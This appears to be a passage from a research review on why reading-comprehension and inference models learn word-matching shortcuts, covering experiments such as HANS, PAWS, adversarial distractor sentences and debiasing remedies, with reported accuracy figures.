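In the second row, the passage came first, but the researchers blocked the option tokens from using it. In the fourth row, they repeated the options after the passage, which recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Both results support causal masking as the main cause. However, the blocking probably also hurt accuracy in other ways, since the score fell well below the passage-last score.

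Ok and Lee also tested two other explanations. Five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, but they should have helped much more if the models were simply unused to seeing the passage last. The models also recalled the options about as well as when the passage came first, or better, which suggests they had not forgotten the options by the time they finished the passage.

BERT-type models, in which every token can use information from every other token, had a gap of only 0.02 points. A model that barely beat guessing would also show no gap, so the experiments that changed what information the options could use are stronger evidence.

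When the passage came last, accuracy was nearly the same as with no passage. The model can still match the options to the question before them, but the passage contributes much less. A trace made with such a prompt could therefore overstate how much a model relies on question-option overlap when the passage comes first. Ok and Lee didn't measure overlap, so this is an inference from how the models work.

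Reasoning before answering roughly halved the gap, from 14.7 to 7.5 points. The reasoning comes after the whole prompt, so its tokens can draw on both the passage and the options.

### Unfinished text and bidirectional models

Left-to-right models learn to predict the next token at every position, so unfinished text is normal input. An unfinished question followed by a complete list of options is less normal, and a model's output may reflect the broken sentence as well as the latest word. Comparing that output with the output for an unfinished question that has no matching word can help separate the two effects.

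The problem is more serious for BERT and other bidirectional models, which process the text as a whole. A new token can change how the model represents every earlier one. The evaluator therefore has to start again with each longer piece of text, a procedure that *When Only Time Will Tell* (2024) calls restart-incrementality. For a text of n tokens, the model processes

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1) / 2

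tokens in total. A 300-token passage requires 45,150 instead of 300.

The larger difficulty is that researchers usually train BERT models for a task on complete texts. *Teaching BERT to Wait* (2022) points out that unfinished texts differ from what the model saw in training. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2020) tested five models on language tasks that required output before the input was complete. BERT did better than the others on complete text, but its performance dropped more on partial text. A jump in BERT's probabilities as words are added may therefore come from the text becoming more complete, regardless of what the new word matches.

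Madureira and Schlangen reduced the problem by training on shortened texts, by waiting for a few more words before taking the output, and by having GPT-2, another language model, continue the text. Kahardipraja, Madureira and Schlangen (2021), in *Towards Incremental Transformers*, also found that training on unfinished texts improved the output for them. These remedies make keyword matching harder to study. Retraining produces a different model, which may match words more or less than the original. Waiting makes it harder to tell which word caused a change, and a generated continuation may add matching words of its own.

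*Incremental Reading for Question Answering* (2019) presents a model designed to read unfinished text. It reads a passage piece by piece, keeps a probability for each token as the start or end of the answer, and can stop as soon as it seems to have found the answer. This is an early method similar to the probability trace, but it was designed to reduce how much text the model reads, and the study doesn't use the probabilities to test for word matching.

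### Showing more of the passage

The closest experiment with ordinary multiple-choice reading tests measures accuracy instead of probability. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* gave a network trained on complete RACE++ passages increasing shares of each test passage, in steps of 10%, always with the full question and options.

On RACE++, CosmosQA and ReClor, accuracy rose roughly linearly as the network received more of the passage, but on the dialogues in DREAM it rose slowly at first. The study concludes that the useful information is spread evenly through the passages in the first three datasets and may be more scattered in DREAM.

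Average accuracy across a dataset can rise in a straight line even if the probabilities for each question jump suddenly. Suppose every question has one decisive sentence, and the network switches from guessing to the right answer when it reads that sentence. If these sentences are equally likely to occur anywhere in a passage, average accuracy will rise in a straight line.

The position of the evidence can matter a great deal. On IBM-Debater, a set of transcribed speeches, the network had to decide whether a speaker was for or against a proposal. It scored 65.0% with the whole transcript, cut off at 512 tokens, and 64.5% with only the first fifth. A random fifth gave 58.0% and the last fifth 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The opening of a speech apparently shows the speaker's side most clearly.

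These curves can't show whether a gain came from a matching word, because each 10% step adds many words at once. A step may add the decisive sentence, a sentence that repeats an option's words, or both. Separating these effects would require smaller steps and a control in which the new text has the same meaning but different words.

### Removing a paragraph

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Multiple-choice Machine Reading Comprehension by Punishing Illogical Interpretations*, came closer to measuring the pull of particular text on each option. They deleted one paragraph at a time from a passage and calculated

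support of a paragraph for an option = score with the paragraph − score without it

If removing a paragraph lowers an option's score, the paragraph was supporting that option. The scores are taken before the softmax, because the softmax would make each option's score depend on the others.

Deleting a paragraph can reveal a possible effect of matching words even when the model answers correctly. In one RACE example, a BERT model correctly chose option B and nothing in its scores indicated a problem, but the third paragraph strongly supported distractors A and D, which shared words with it. In another example, a paragraph supported the correct option, which also shared words with it, so deletion alone doesn't show whether the effect is harmful.

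Ju and colleagues then scored each question for misplaced support, meaning support for wrong options or opposition to the right one. They sorted the test questions by this score, divided them into 20 equal groups, and compared each group's score with the models' accuracy on that group. Across three datasets and two models, the correlations were between −0.92 and −0.99, so the models did worse where more support was misplaced.

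The correlations are so strong partly because support for a wrong option raises its score, which makes an error more likely almost by definition. Averaging over large groups also removes much of the variation between questions. The measure counts all misplaced support, whatever caused it, and the researchers didn't compare it with a count of shared words, so only the examples link it to word overlap. They could have tested that link by rewording the third paragraph so that it no longer shared words with A and D.

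### Attention and human reading times

Models also assign attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others and are sometimes taken as a sign of which words matter. *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared these weights with the time people spend on each word. An eye tracker recorded Chinese students' reading as they read a question, then a passage, and then chose from four options. The study used 800 questions adapted from RACE.

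The researchers first checked whether simple matching could answer these questions. One program compared the spelling of content words in the passage and each option, and another compared their meanings. Each program averaged the similarity over every pair of words and chose the option with the highest average, according to *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization* (2021), an earlier version of the study.

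| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Matching by spelling | 25.6% |
| Matching by meaning | 27.3% |
| BERT-type models before training on the task | 37.1% |
| BERT-type models after training on the task | 73% |
| Students | 77.9% |

These programs did little better than guessing, but they didn't use the question, and most of the word pairs they averaged had nothing to do with the answer. Using only the most similar pair, still without the question, gave about the same result. A program that first used the question to find the relevant sentence might do better.

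The researchers then predicted how long people looked at each word. A word's similarity to the words in the question correlated with reading time at only about 0.2. Attention weights from BERT-type models reached about 0.5 even before the models were trained on the task. Training improved predictions for questions about details but not for questions about the whole passage.

People spent more time on lines that were relevant to the question, so their reading depended on the task, but not much on whether a word resembled one in the question. The comparison favours the BERT-type models, however, because the researchers combined 144 attention weights for each word and fitted them to the reading times. Even untrained models reached about 0.3, as did a plain average of the trained models' attention weights.

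The resemblance between attention and reading time doesn't show that the models answered the way people do. A model can attend to a word that doesn't affect its answer, and a person may look at a line longer because it is hard to understand. Researchers still have to delete or replace a highly attended word to find out whether it affects which option the model chooses. Zou and colleagues don't report separate results for numbers.

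### Why numbers could be strong cues

There are good reasons to expect large jumps at numbers. These reasons are mostly conjectures about models, though some of the underlying facts are easy to check in texts.

The sliding window used on MCTest gives extra weight to rare words, which include many specific numbers. Neural models don't apply that formula, but they may learn a similar preference if rare matches often lead to correct answers in training. In the HotpotQA question about Smyrna, for example, searching for "2010" is enough to find the sentence with the answer.

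Numbers also tend to keep the same form. A writer can rephrase "the club had grown" in many ways, such as "more children had joined", but has fewer ways to rephrase "30", such as spelling it out or writing "two and a half dozen". A number in the question is therefore likely to reappear unchanged in the passage.

A passage usually contains few numbers, so a question that asks how many or when has few candidate answers. Rondeau and Hazen found that SQuAD questions were easier for their six systems when the answer was a name, date or number. But that result concerns the type of answer and combines numbers with names, so it doesn't show that a number in the question makes a model more likely to choose an option that repeats it.

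Other experiments with shared words don't isolate numbers either. Cao and colleagues found that content words other than names mattered most to BERT on SQuAD, but their test didn't separate numbers from nouns, verbs and adjectives. Jia and Liang altered names and adjectives as well as numbers in their distractor sentences. There is therefore much stronger evidence that content words influence models than that numbers have a special effect.

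A model may split "2010" into several tokens, and the first may be shared with "2011" and "2015". If p(A) rises at that first token, the model has processed only part of a possible match. Measuring the change over the whole number is safer, especially when comparing it with an ordinary word that takes a single token.

An evaluator could test these explanations separately in the club example. If the jump at "30" disappears when option A reads "Because thirty children had to travel", the exact form of the number matters. If replacing the number with a rare surname in both the question and option A produces an equally large jump, rarity is a better explanation than anything particular to numbers.

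## Why do models learn to match words, and what weakens the habit?

A jump at "30" in a probability trace could show that a trained model relies on a matching number, but not how it learned to do so. Developers don't deliberately train neural reading models to match words. Training only raises the probability of correct answers, so the habit must come from the training questions and from what a network learns from them first.

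### The easy gain comes first

A network's loss on a question is −log p, where p is the probability it gives the correct answer. Guessing among four options gives p = 0.25 and a loss of 1.39. Suppose that the option with the most matching words is correct on 90 of 100 training questions. A network that learns only to give this option a probability of 0.9, and splits the rest equally among the other three, has an average loss of

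0.9 × (−log 0.9) + 0.1 × (−log 0.033) ≈ 0.43

One simple rule has removed more than two thirds of the loss.

At that point, training stops changing how much the network relies on the rule. Each of the 90 questions pushes the matching option's score up in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and each of the other ten pushes it down in proportion to 0.9. The pushes in each direction add up to 9, so they cancel. To lower the loss further, the network has to learn something else, such as what the passage says. If that takes much longer to learn, training may end first. The network may also memorise the ten exceptions instead.

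### Pairs of questions with and without a shortcut

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested whether real models learn in this order. They built two datasets from SQuAD in which every question has a shortcut version and a challenging version that requires the model to recognise a paraphrase. They made the paraphrases by machine-translating text from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English.

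In the first dataset, the shortcut is to pick the only phrase of the type the question requires. The researchers reworded "who", "when" and "where" questions so that at most 25% of a question's content words still occurred in the sentence with the answer. They kept the whole passage for the challenging version, but for the shortcut version they deleted the other sentences that contained a phrase of the same type. For a question about when Luther graduated, the full passage contains both 1501, when he entered university, and 1506, when he received his master's degree. The shortcut version contains only 1506.

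In the second dataset, the shortcut is word matching. The researchers chose questions that had at least 75% of their content words in the answer sentence, then reworded that sentence so that it had at most 25% of them. The shortcut version contains both sentences, and the challenging version contains only the reworded one. For example, one question is "Why do these defections occur?" The original sentence contains "these defections occur", which the reworded sentence replaces with "these errors are caused by".

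The datasets contain 7,072 and 8,514 pairs. In a hand check of 80 questions, 76 were answerable. The shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut questions, but six of the 36 answerable challenging questions didn't require the paraphrase.

Lai and colleagues measured how hard the shortcut and challenging versions are to learn by training BERT on each separately. On the first dataset, BERT reached an F1 of 90% on its training questions after 250 steps with the shortcut version and 350 with the challenging version. They also blocked units in the last layer to limit how much information reached the part of the network that picks the answer. BERT needed 96 unblocked units to reach 91% on the shortcut questions and 384 on the challenging ones. Training smaller networks from scratch would be a stricter test, because the earlier layers here still worked at full size.

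The shortcut passages in the first dataset also contain fewer candidate answers, which would make them easier for any method, including careful reading. That objection doesn't apply to the second dataset, where BERT learned the shortcut passages faster even though they have an extra sentence.

The researchers then trained BERT and BiDAF on mixtures of the two versions and tracked the gap in F1 between shortcut and challenging test questions. The gap always widened quickly at first, because the models improved faster on the shortcut questions. When only 10% of the training questions had a shortcut, BiDAF's gap on the first dataset peaked at 0.27 and later narrowed to 0.24. When 90% had one, BiDAF's score on shortcut questions stayed at about 85%, and its score on challenging questions barely changed for the next 800 steps. Because the gap narrowed only slightly at 10%, much of what remains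 is probably due to paraphrases being harder regardless of the training data.

Changing the proportion of shortcut questions in the training data had a larger effect on the final scores. BiDAF scored 69% on the first dataset's challenging questions after training only on challenging questions, but 55% when 90% of its training questions had a shortcut. Its score on shortcut questions stayed fairly steady. Lai and colleagues conclude that a high proportion of shortcut questions makes it harder for a model to learn to recognise paraphrases.

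A simpler possible explanation is that BiDAF saw too few questions that required the paraphrase. The training set stayed the same size, so when 90% of it was shortcut questions, only about 630 questions required the paraphrase, down from 6,306. The shortcut questions also contained a paraphrase that BiDAF could have learned from, but it evidently learned less from them. We would need to train it on the 630 challenging questions alone to find out whether the shortcut questions hinder learning or merely fail to help.

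### Which shortcuts models prefer

A model may learn one shortcut before others that work equally well. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions for which every shortcut under study gives the correct answer. They then tested the models on a separate group of questions for each shortcut, for which only that shortcut gives the correct answer. A higher score on one group suggests that the model relies more on that group's shortcut.

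For span questions, they compared three shortcuts:

- position, which works if the answer is in the first sentence
- word matching, which works if the answer is in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question
- answer type, which works if the passage contains only one name, date or other entity of the type the question asks for

Both models preferred position throughout training, though they also picked up some of the other two.

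For multiple-choice questions, one shortcut was to choose the option that overlapped most with the passage and question combined. The other was to rely on the single word most strongly associated with correct options, which was "and" in RACE. Several of the cues that Huang and Zhu found in RACE, including "above" and "may", were almost as strongly associated. The models relied more on overlap early in training, but more on the single word by the end.

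Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a network of this kind may already be able to detect repeated words through its attention weights, whereas it needs hundreds of steps to learn that a particular word is useful in a dataset. If so, models start matching words early because they have little to learn first.

To put a number on how easily a model learns each shortcut, the researchers used description length. They split a set of examples into blocks of increasing size and trained a model on the earlier blocks to predict the answers in the next. Each correct answer costs

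−log₂ p bits

where p is the probability the model gave it. A probability of 0.5 costs one bit and 0.25 costs two. The total is small if the model can predict well after seeing few examples. The table gives the totals in thousands of bits for sets of examples on which only the named shortcut works.

| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Position | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| SQuAD | Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 |
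| SQuAD | Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| RACE | Telltale word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| RACE | Overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |

The totals depend on the number of examples, so they are comparable only within a dataset. Guessing among four options takes two bits per question, or 6,000 bits for the 3,000 RACE questions. BERT needed about 1.4 bits per question with the overlap shortcut available and only 0.17 with the telltale word.

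Description length doesn't predict every preference. Word matching had the shortest description length for RoBERTa on SQuAD, but RoBERTa preferred the position shortcut when both worked. The researchers also plotted the loss around networks that used each shortcut, and found that the preferred shortcuts tended to lie in deeper and flatter regions, where small changes to the network do little harm. This evidence is weaker because it comes from inspecting plots along two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions.

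### Where the matching words come from

A model can only learn a shortcut that works on many of its training questions, and people wrote most of those questions. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, asked whether writers who save effort produce questions that are easier to answer by shortcuts. They had 73 crowdworkers write 1,225 four-option questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and recorded each writer's keystrokes and working time.

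For each writer, they calculated several signs of low effort, such as working quickly, listing the correct answer first and copying from the passage. They measured copying by the longest sequence of words that a question or option shares with the passage in the same order. They also measured word overlap between each writer's own questions to see whether the writer kept reusing a formula. Copying is therefore the sign most relevant to keyword matching.

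Someone who works quickly may simply be skilled. To check this, the researchers gave 49 of the writers cognitive reflection tests, which use puzzles with a tempting wrong answer that a little thought would rule out. The signs of low effort correlated moderately with the test scores, which supports treating those signs as evidence of mental shortcuts.

Malaviya and colleagues then built a program that chose answer options mainly by their overlap with the passage and question. It answered 42.3% of all questions correctly. This program and several models that saw only part of the input generally did better on questions from the writers who showed the strongest signs of low effort. The researchers also read the questions and found that those writers' questions more often required only simple word matching and were more often invalid.

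Training on such questions seems to make a model slightly worse at answering other people's. A model trained on questions from the third of writers who copied the most scored 83.8% on the remaining questions, compared with an average of 86.9% for models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers. There was no such loss for writers who reused their own wording. The training sets had fewer than 400 questions, so the three-point difference is uncertain. The experiment also measured accuracy, not reliance on matching words, so it only partly supports the idea that writers' copying teaches models to match words.

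Writers were not noticeably more likely to take these shortcuts when passages were longer or contained fewer names, or after they had written many questions. Choosing different passages or shortening writers' shifts may therefore not help much.

### Adding questions that the shortcut gets wrong

The most direct remedy is to add anti-shortcut examples to the training set until matching words no longer helps. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of these examples from 0% to 100% in training sets of 5,000 SQuAD questions or 4,000 RACE questions, to find the share at which BERT scored equally well on shortcut and anti-shortcut examples.

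The scores were equal at 70% anti-shortcut examples for position, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for overlap between an option and the text. For word matching and answer type on SQuAD, BERT did better on the shortcut examples at almost every proportion. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that shortcuts that are easier to learn need fewer anti-shortcut examples. One might expect the reverse, and they cite work by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which easily extracted cues needed more counterexamples on simple grammatical tasks.

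Equal scores may not be the right target, though. A careful reader may also find the answer more easily when it is in the sentence that most resembles the question, so some gap could remain in a model that doesn't use the shortcut. For overlap, when 90% of the questions are anti-shortcut examples, the option with the most overlap is right only 10% of the time, and a model can gain by avoiding it. With four options, a cue unrelated to the answer would be right 25% of the time, so 75% of the questions would be anti-shortcut examples.

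This remedy also lowers accuracy on ordinary questions. Scores on the shortcut examples fell once their share dropped below the balance point. Anti-shortcut examples are also expensive to collect, and *QuALITY* had to pay writers bonuses for questions that people could not answer with a hurried search.

Unanswerable questions can also discourage word matching, since a passage may repeat a question's words without answering it. According to the survey by Ho and colleagues, Tran and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes such questions, were more robust on answerable questions than models trained on the original SQuAD.

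### Training on misleading passages

Researchers can automatically produce training examples that discourage word matching by adding misleading sentences to existing passages. Jia and Liang generated a distractor sentence for each SQuAD training question, without the human corrections, and trained a BiDAF network on both the original and altered passages. Its F1 on their strict test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, while its score on ordinary questions fell only from 75.8 to 75.1.

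They then changed the attack slightly by putting the distractor sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end and using different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". The retrained network scored 39.2, barely above the 34.3 of a network without the extra training. It had apparently learned other shortcuts, such as ignoring the last sentence and a short list of fake answers.

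Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both patterns by inserting each distractor sentence at a random place and drawing the fake answer from all the SQuAD training answers of the right type. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF on data in which 20% of the examples had a distractor sentence. The table gives F1 scores.

| Distractors in training | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor last | Distractor first | Random place | First, new fake answers |
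|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.0 |
| Always last, fixed fake answers | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 46.9 |
| Random place, varied fake answers | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

Varied training works about equally well on all four attacks, but it lowers the score on ordinary questions by roughly one point. When Wang and Bansal always put the distractor sentence first in training, the model scored 79.8 on attacks at the start of the passage but 60.2 on attacks at the end.

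They also gave the model a signal for each word that had a synonym or antonym in the other text. With varied training, this raised the score on the original attack from 77.0 to 78.9 and recovered nearly all the loss on ordinary questions. Without that training, the signal raised the attack score by only two points, to 44.6, probably because ordinary SQuAD questions give a model too few chances to learn that antonyms matter. About a third of the remaining errors were answers taken from the distractor sentence, and nearly two thirds were on questions the model got wrong even without the distractor.

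All of these tests insert a single sentence that imitates the question. A model that passes them may still fail if someone rewords the sentence that contains the real answer, as Levy and colleagues did.

Another kind of adversarial training changes the vectors that represent words rather than the text itself, using gradients to find small changes that raise the loss. It requires no distractor sentences, but the evidence that it protects against them is mixed. According to *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019), it improves general performance but isn't suited to defending against attacks that people design. *Adversarial Training for Machine Reading Comprehension with Virtual Embeddings* (2021) reports a gain of about five points over RoBERTa-base on Jia and Liang's attacks, and about one more for a variant that treats the passage and the question separately.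 Training on varied distractor sentences produced a much larger gain, though on a different model.

### Training alongside a biased model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, keep the training questions as they are and reduce what a model can gain by matching words. They first build a biased model that can do little else. Then they train the main model on the product of the two models' probabilities:

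p̂ᵢ = pᵢbᵢ / (p₁b₁ + … + pₙbₙ)

Here pᵢ is the main model's probability for answer i, and bᵢ is the biased model's. Training lowers the loss on p̂ by updating only the main model, which is then tested without the biased model.

In the club example, suppose the biased model gives option A ("Because 30 children had to travel") a probability of 0.8 and the correct option B 0.2. If the main model gives both options equal probability, the combined probability of B is also 0.2, so training raises the main model's score for B in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. On a question where word matching favors the correct option, that option's combined probability is 0.8, so the increase is proportional to only 0.2. The main model therefore learns mostly from questions where word matching favors a wrong answer.

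Clark and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each question by 1 minus the probability the biased model assigns to the correct answer. They also tried having the main model set the biased model's influence on each question, by raising bᵢ to a power g. The main model tended to set g close to zero, which switches the biased model off, so they added a penalty to discourage this.

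For SQuAD, their biased model scored each sentence by the words it shared with the question, giving rare words more weight. The table gives F1 on Jia and Liang's strict test and on ordinary SQuAD.

| Method | Strict test | Ordinary SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 42.5 | 80.6 |
| Reweighting | 41.6 | 80.6 |
| Product of the two models | 47.2 | 78.6 |
| Learned trust | 42.3 | 80.4 |
| Learned trust with penalty | 51.8 | 75.9 |

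Reweighting probably failed because the biased model gives every word in a sentence the same score. In a 20-word sentence, no word can have a probability above 0.05. Every question then gets a weight between 0.95 and 1, so training barely differs from normal.

The best method gains nine points on the attack and loses nearly five on ordinary questions. That gain is probably overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty using the test set. They also left numbers and pronouns out of the biased model's word counts, knowing that the distractor sentences never repeat the question's numbers or pronouns. When they counted all words, the best method scored 48.3 on the attack and 74.1 on ordinary SQuAD. Leaving numbers out also means the training does little to discourage a model from matching them.

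Clark and colleagues also point out that the main model learns little from questions the biased model already solves, which wastes part of the training data.

This method requires researchers to know the shortcut in advance. If they don't, they can train a deliberately weak model and treat the examples it gets wrong as likely exceptions to whatever shortcuts it has learned. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, do this and then mix the vector of each example the weak model gets right with the vector of an exception that has the same label:

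mixed vector = (1 − λ) × (vector of the solved example) + λ × (vector of the exception)

λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the solved example always contributes at least half. The label stays correct, but the shortcut predicts it less reliably.

On three tasks that compare pairs of texts, the method from Korakakis and colleagues raised average accuracy from 50.7% to 67.1% on sets where the usual shortcuts fail, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.4%. The product of two models reached 61.0% on the same sets. Korakakis and colleagues didn't test reading comprehension, and it isn't obvious how to apply the method to span extraction, where each answer is a place in a passage, so two questions don't share a label. In multiple-choice tests, one could perhaps mix correct options with each other.

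### Rewriting questions and distractors

Researchers can also remove matching words from the training questions. In *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2021) took the content words that a SQuAD question shared with its passage and replaced them with random synonyms from a dictionary database. For example, "What is heresy mainly at odds with?" became "What is heterodoxy mainly at odds with?" They kept a new question only if it overlapped less with the passage than the original did, which left about 70,000 to add to the original questions.

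BERT-base then gave the exact answer to 73.6% of test questions with an overlap of 0.3 or less, up from 70.9%, and its overall score hardly changed. BERT-large gained only 0.5 points on those questions and lost 1.4 on the rest. Substituting random synonyms also damages some questions. For example, "How many documents remain classified?" became "How many text file remain classified?"

A neural network can write new questions instead, but training on them can strengthen the habit. All four question generators that the researchers examined produced questions with more overlap than SQuAD's own, and adding the questions from one of them lowered BERT-base's score on low-overlap questions to 69.3%. Adding questions from another generator raised the score to 73.5%, almost as much as the synonyms did, even though these questions also had high overlap. Low overlap therefore can't be the only property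 of new questions that helps.

In multiple-choice tests, the equivalent step is to repeat the question's words in the distractors too, as NCCPA advises exam writers to do. In the club example, a writer could pair "Because the club had grown to 30 children" with "Because the 30 children in the club had to travel", so that neither option stands out for its matching words. Overdoing this would make matching words a sign of a wrong answer.

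### Gaps in the research on remedies

Work on these remedies has been narrow. The survey by Ho and colleagues, which covers research up to 2023, lists 13 studies of remedies in reading comprehension, five of them as tested on Jia and Liang's distractor sentences. Clark and colleagues also used those sentences, although the survey lists their study under other tests. Ho and colleagues therefore call for more public test sets built from other datasets. They also call for more work on unknown shortcuts and for checks that altered passages are natural and still have the same answer.

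Wu and colleagues have since filled part of this gap with passages from Wikipedia's edit history, covering nine reading datasets. Three people checked 210 SQuAD 2.0 cases in which an edit had made at least one BERT-type model fail, and judged that the correct answer could still be found in 86% of them. The researchers also tested large language models on the edits that caused the BERT-type models the most trouble. On the SQuAD questions, the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 93.2% to 85.9%. Some of that drop may come from edits that left no findable correct answer. Ordinary edits also change much more than word overlap, so these sets test general robustness better than they test matching.

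Training on edited passages helped a little. The F1 score of DeBERTa-large, a later variant of BERT, rose from 78.5 to 81.5 on the difficult edited SQuAD passages and fell by less than a point on the original versions. The much smaller DistilBERT gained four points on the edited passages but lost seven on the originals. Training on artificial changes to words and letters sometimes helped more than training on real edits.

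Ho and colleagues also ask whether models rely less on shortcuts when they write out their reasoning before answering. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown don't settle this, because their experiments measured how much models gain from the answer options, not whether reasoning makes a model less likely to follow matching words in a passage.

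## Is this the same heuristic that models use in inference and paraphrase tasks?

Korakakis and colleagues tested their remedy on tasks that compare pairs of texts, not on reading comprehension. Their result is relevant to reading comprehension only if models match words in much the same way in both kinds of task. The most studied of these text-pair tasks is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

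### Three rules that fail in inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models rely on three rules, each a special case of the one before:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of its words. This rule wrongly accepts "The doctor paid the actor" after "The doctor was paid by the actor."
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This rule wrongly accepts "The actor danced" after "The doctor near the actor danced."
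- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This rule wrongly accepts "The artist slept" after "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

These rules usually give the right label in training. MNLI, a standard inference dataset with 392,702 training pairs, has 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, so a model can learn an exception for negation and keep the rule.

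McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test set called HANS from templates. For each rule, five templates produce pairs that the rule gets right and five produce pairs that it gets wrong, with 1,000 pairs per template. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". Both hypotheses use only words from their premises. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so a model can't answer by judging how plausible a hypothesis is.

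The table covers four models trained on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which receives each sentence's grammatical structure; and BERT. Each of the last three columns gives accuracy first on pairs where the rule is right, then on pairs where it is wrong. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
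| DA | 72% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 97% / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 2% | 96% / 6% | 93% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% |

Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, averaging 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). Nearly all of the models' errors come from labeling non-entailments as entailments.

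BERT misclassified every pair with a swapped subject and object, although earlier work had shown that it can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed most of the failure to the training data. When they added 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of HANS and barely changed on MNLI. DA still got only 26% of the pairs that contradict the overlap rule right, because it can't detect word order.

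### Paraphrases with swapped words

In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. A standard training set, Quora Question Pairs, has about 1,000 pairs made of exactly the same words, and about 80% of them are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, created a test set with many more exceptions, using these steps:

1. A program labels each word in a sentence by its part of speech, and each name as a person, place or organisation.
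2. It puts the sentence's own words back into slots with the same labels, but in a different order. "Flights from New York to Florida" can become "Flights from Florida to New York".
3. A language model picks the most natural result, and the program drops it if it is much less likely than the original sentence.
4. People correct or reject the new sentence, and five others judge whether the pair is a paraphrase.

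Swapping words mostly produces non-paraphrases. For sentences from Wikipedia, the researchers balanced these with paraphrases made by translating into German and back, which often changes the word order but keeps the meaning.

BERT trained on the Quora pairs scored 90.5% on ordinary Quora pairs and 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would do nearly as well. With about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its training data, BERT scored 85.0% on PAWS, and its Quora score did not drop. A simpler model that used only single words and pairs of adjacent words rose from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS. As with HANS, BERT could learn to use word order once the training examples required it.

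### What happens when few words match

HANS and PAWS test only pairs with high overlap. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* instead looks for paraphrases that share as few words as possible.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, examined the whole range of word overlap in NLI. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, tested them on another NLI dataset, SNLI, and sorted the results by the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise.

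| Overlap | BERT, entailment | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 78.5% | 93.8% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
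| No words | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

The models lean strongly towards entailment only when every word matches. When few words match, they often reject true entailments, such as "People are outside" after "A couple sits in the grass". Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. They tried three remedies, including the product of two models described above. All three helped at least somewhat with full-overlap non-entailments, but none helped with low-overlap entailments.

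Low-overlap entailments may also simply be harder. To accept the example about the couple, a model has to know that couples are people and that grass is usually outdoors. A model that missed either connection would answer "non-entailment" without using an overlap rule. BERT's accuracy on entailments also rises slightly when no words match, which a simple overlap rule wouldn't predict.

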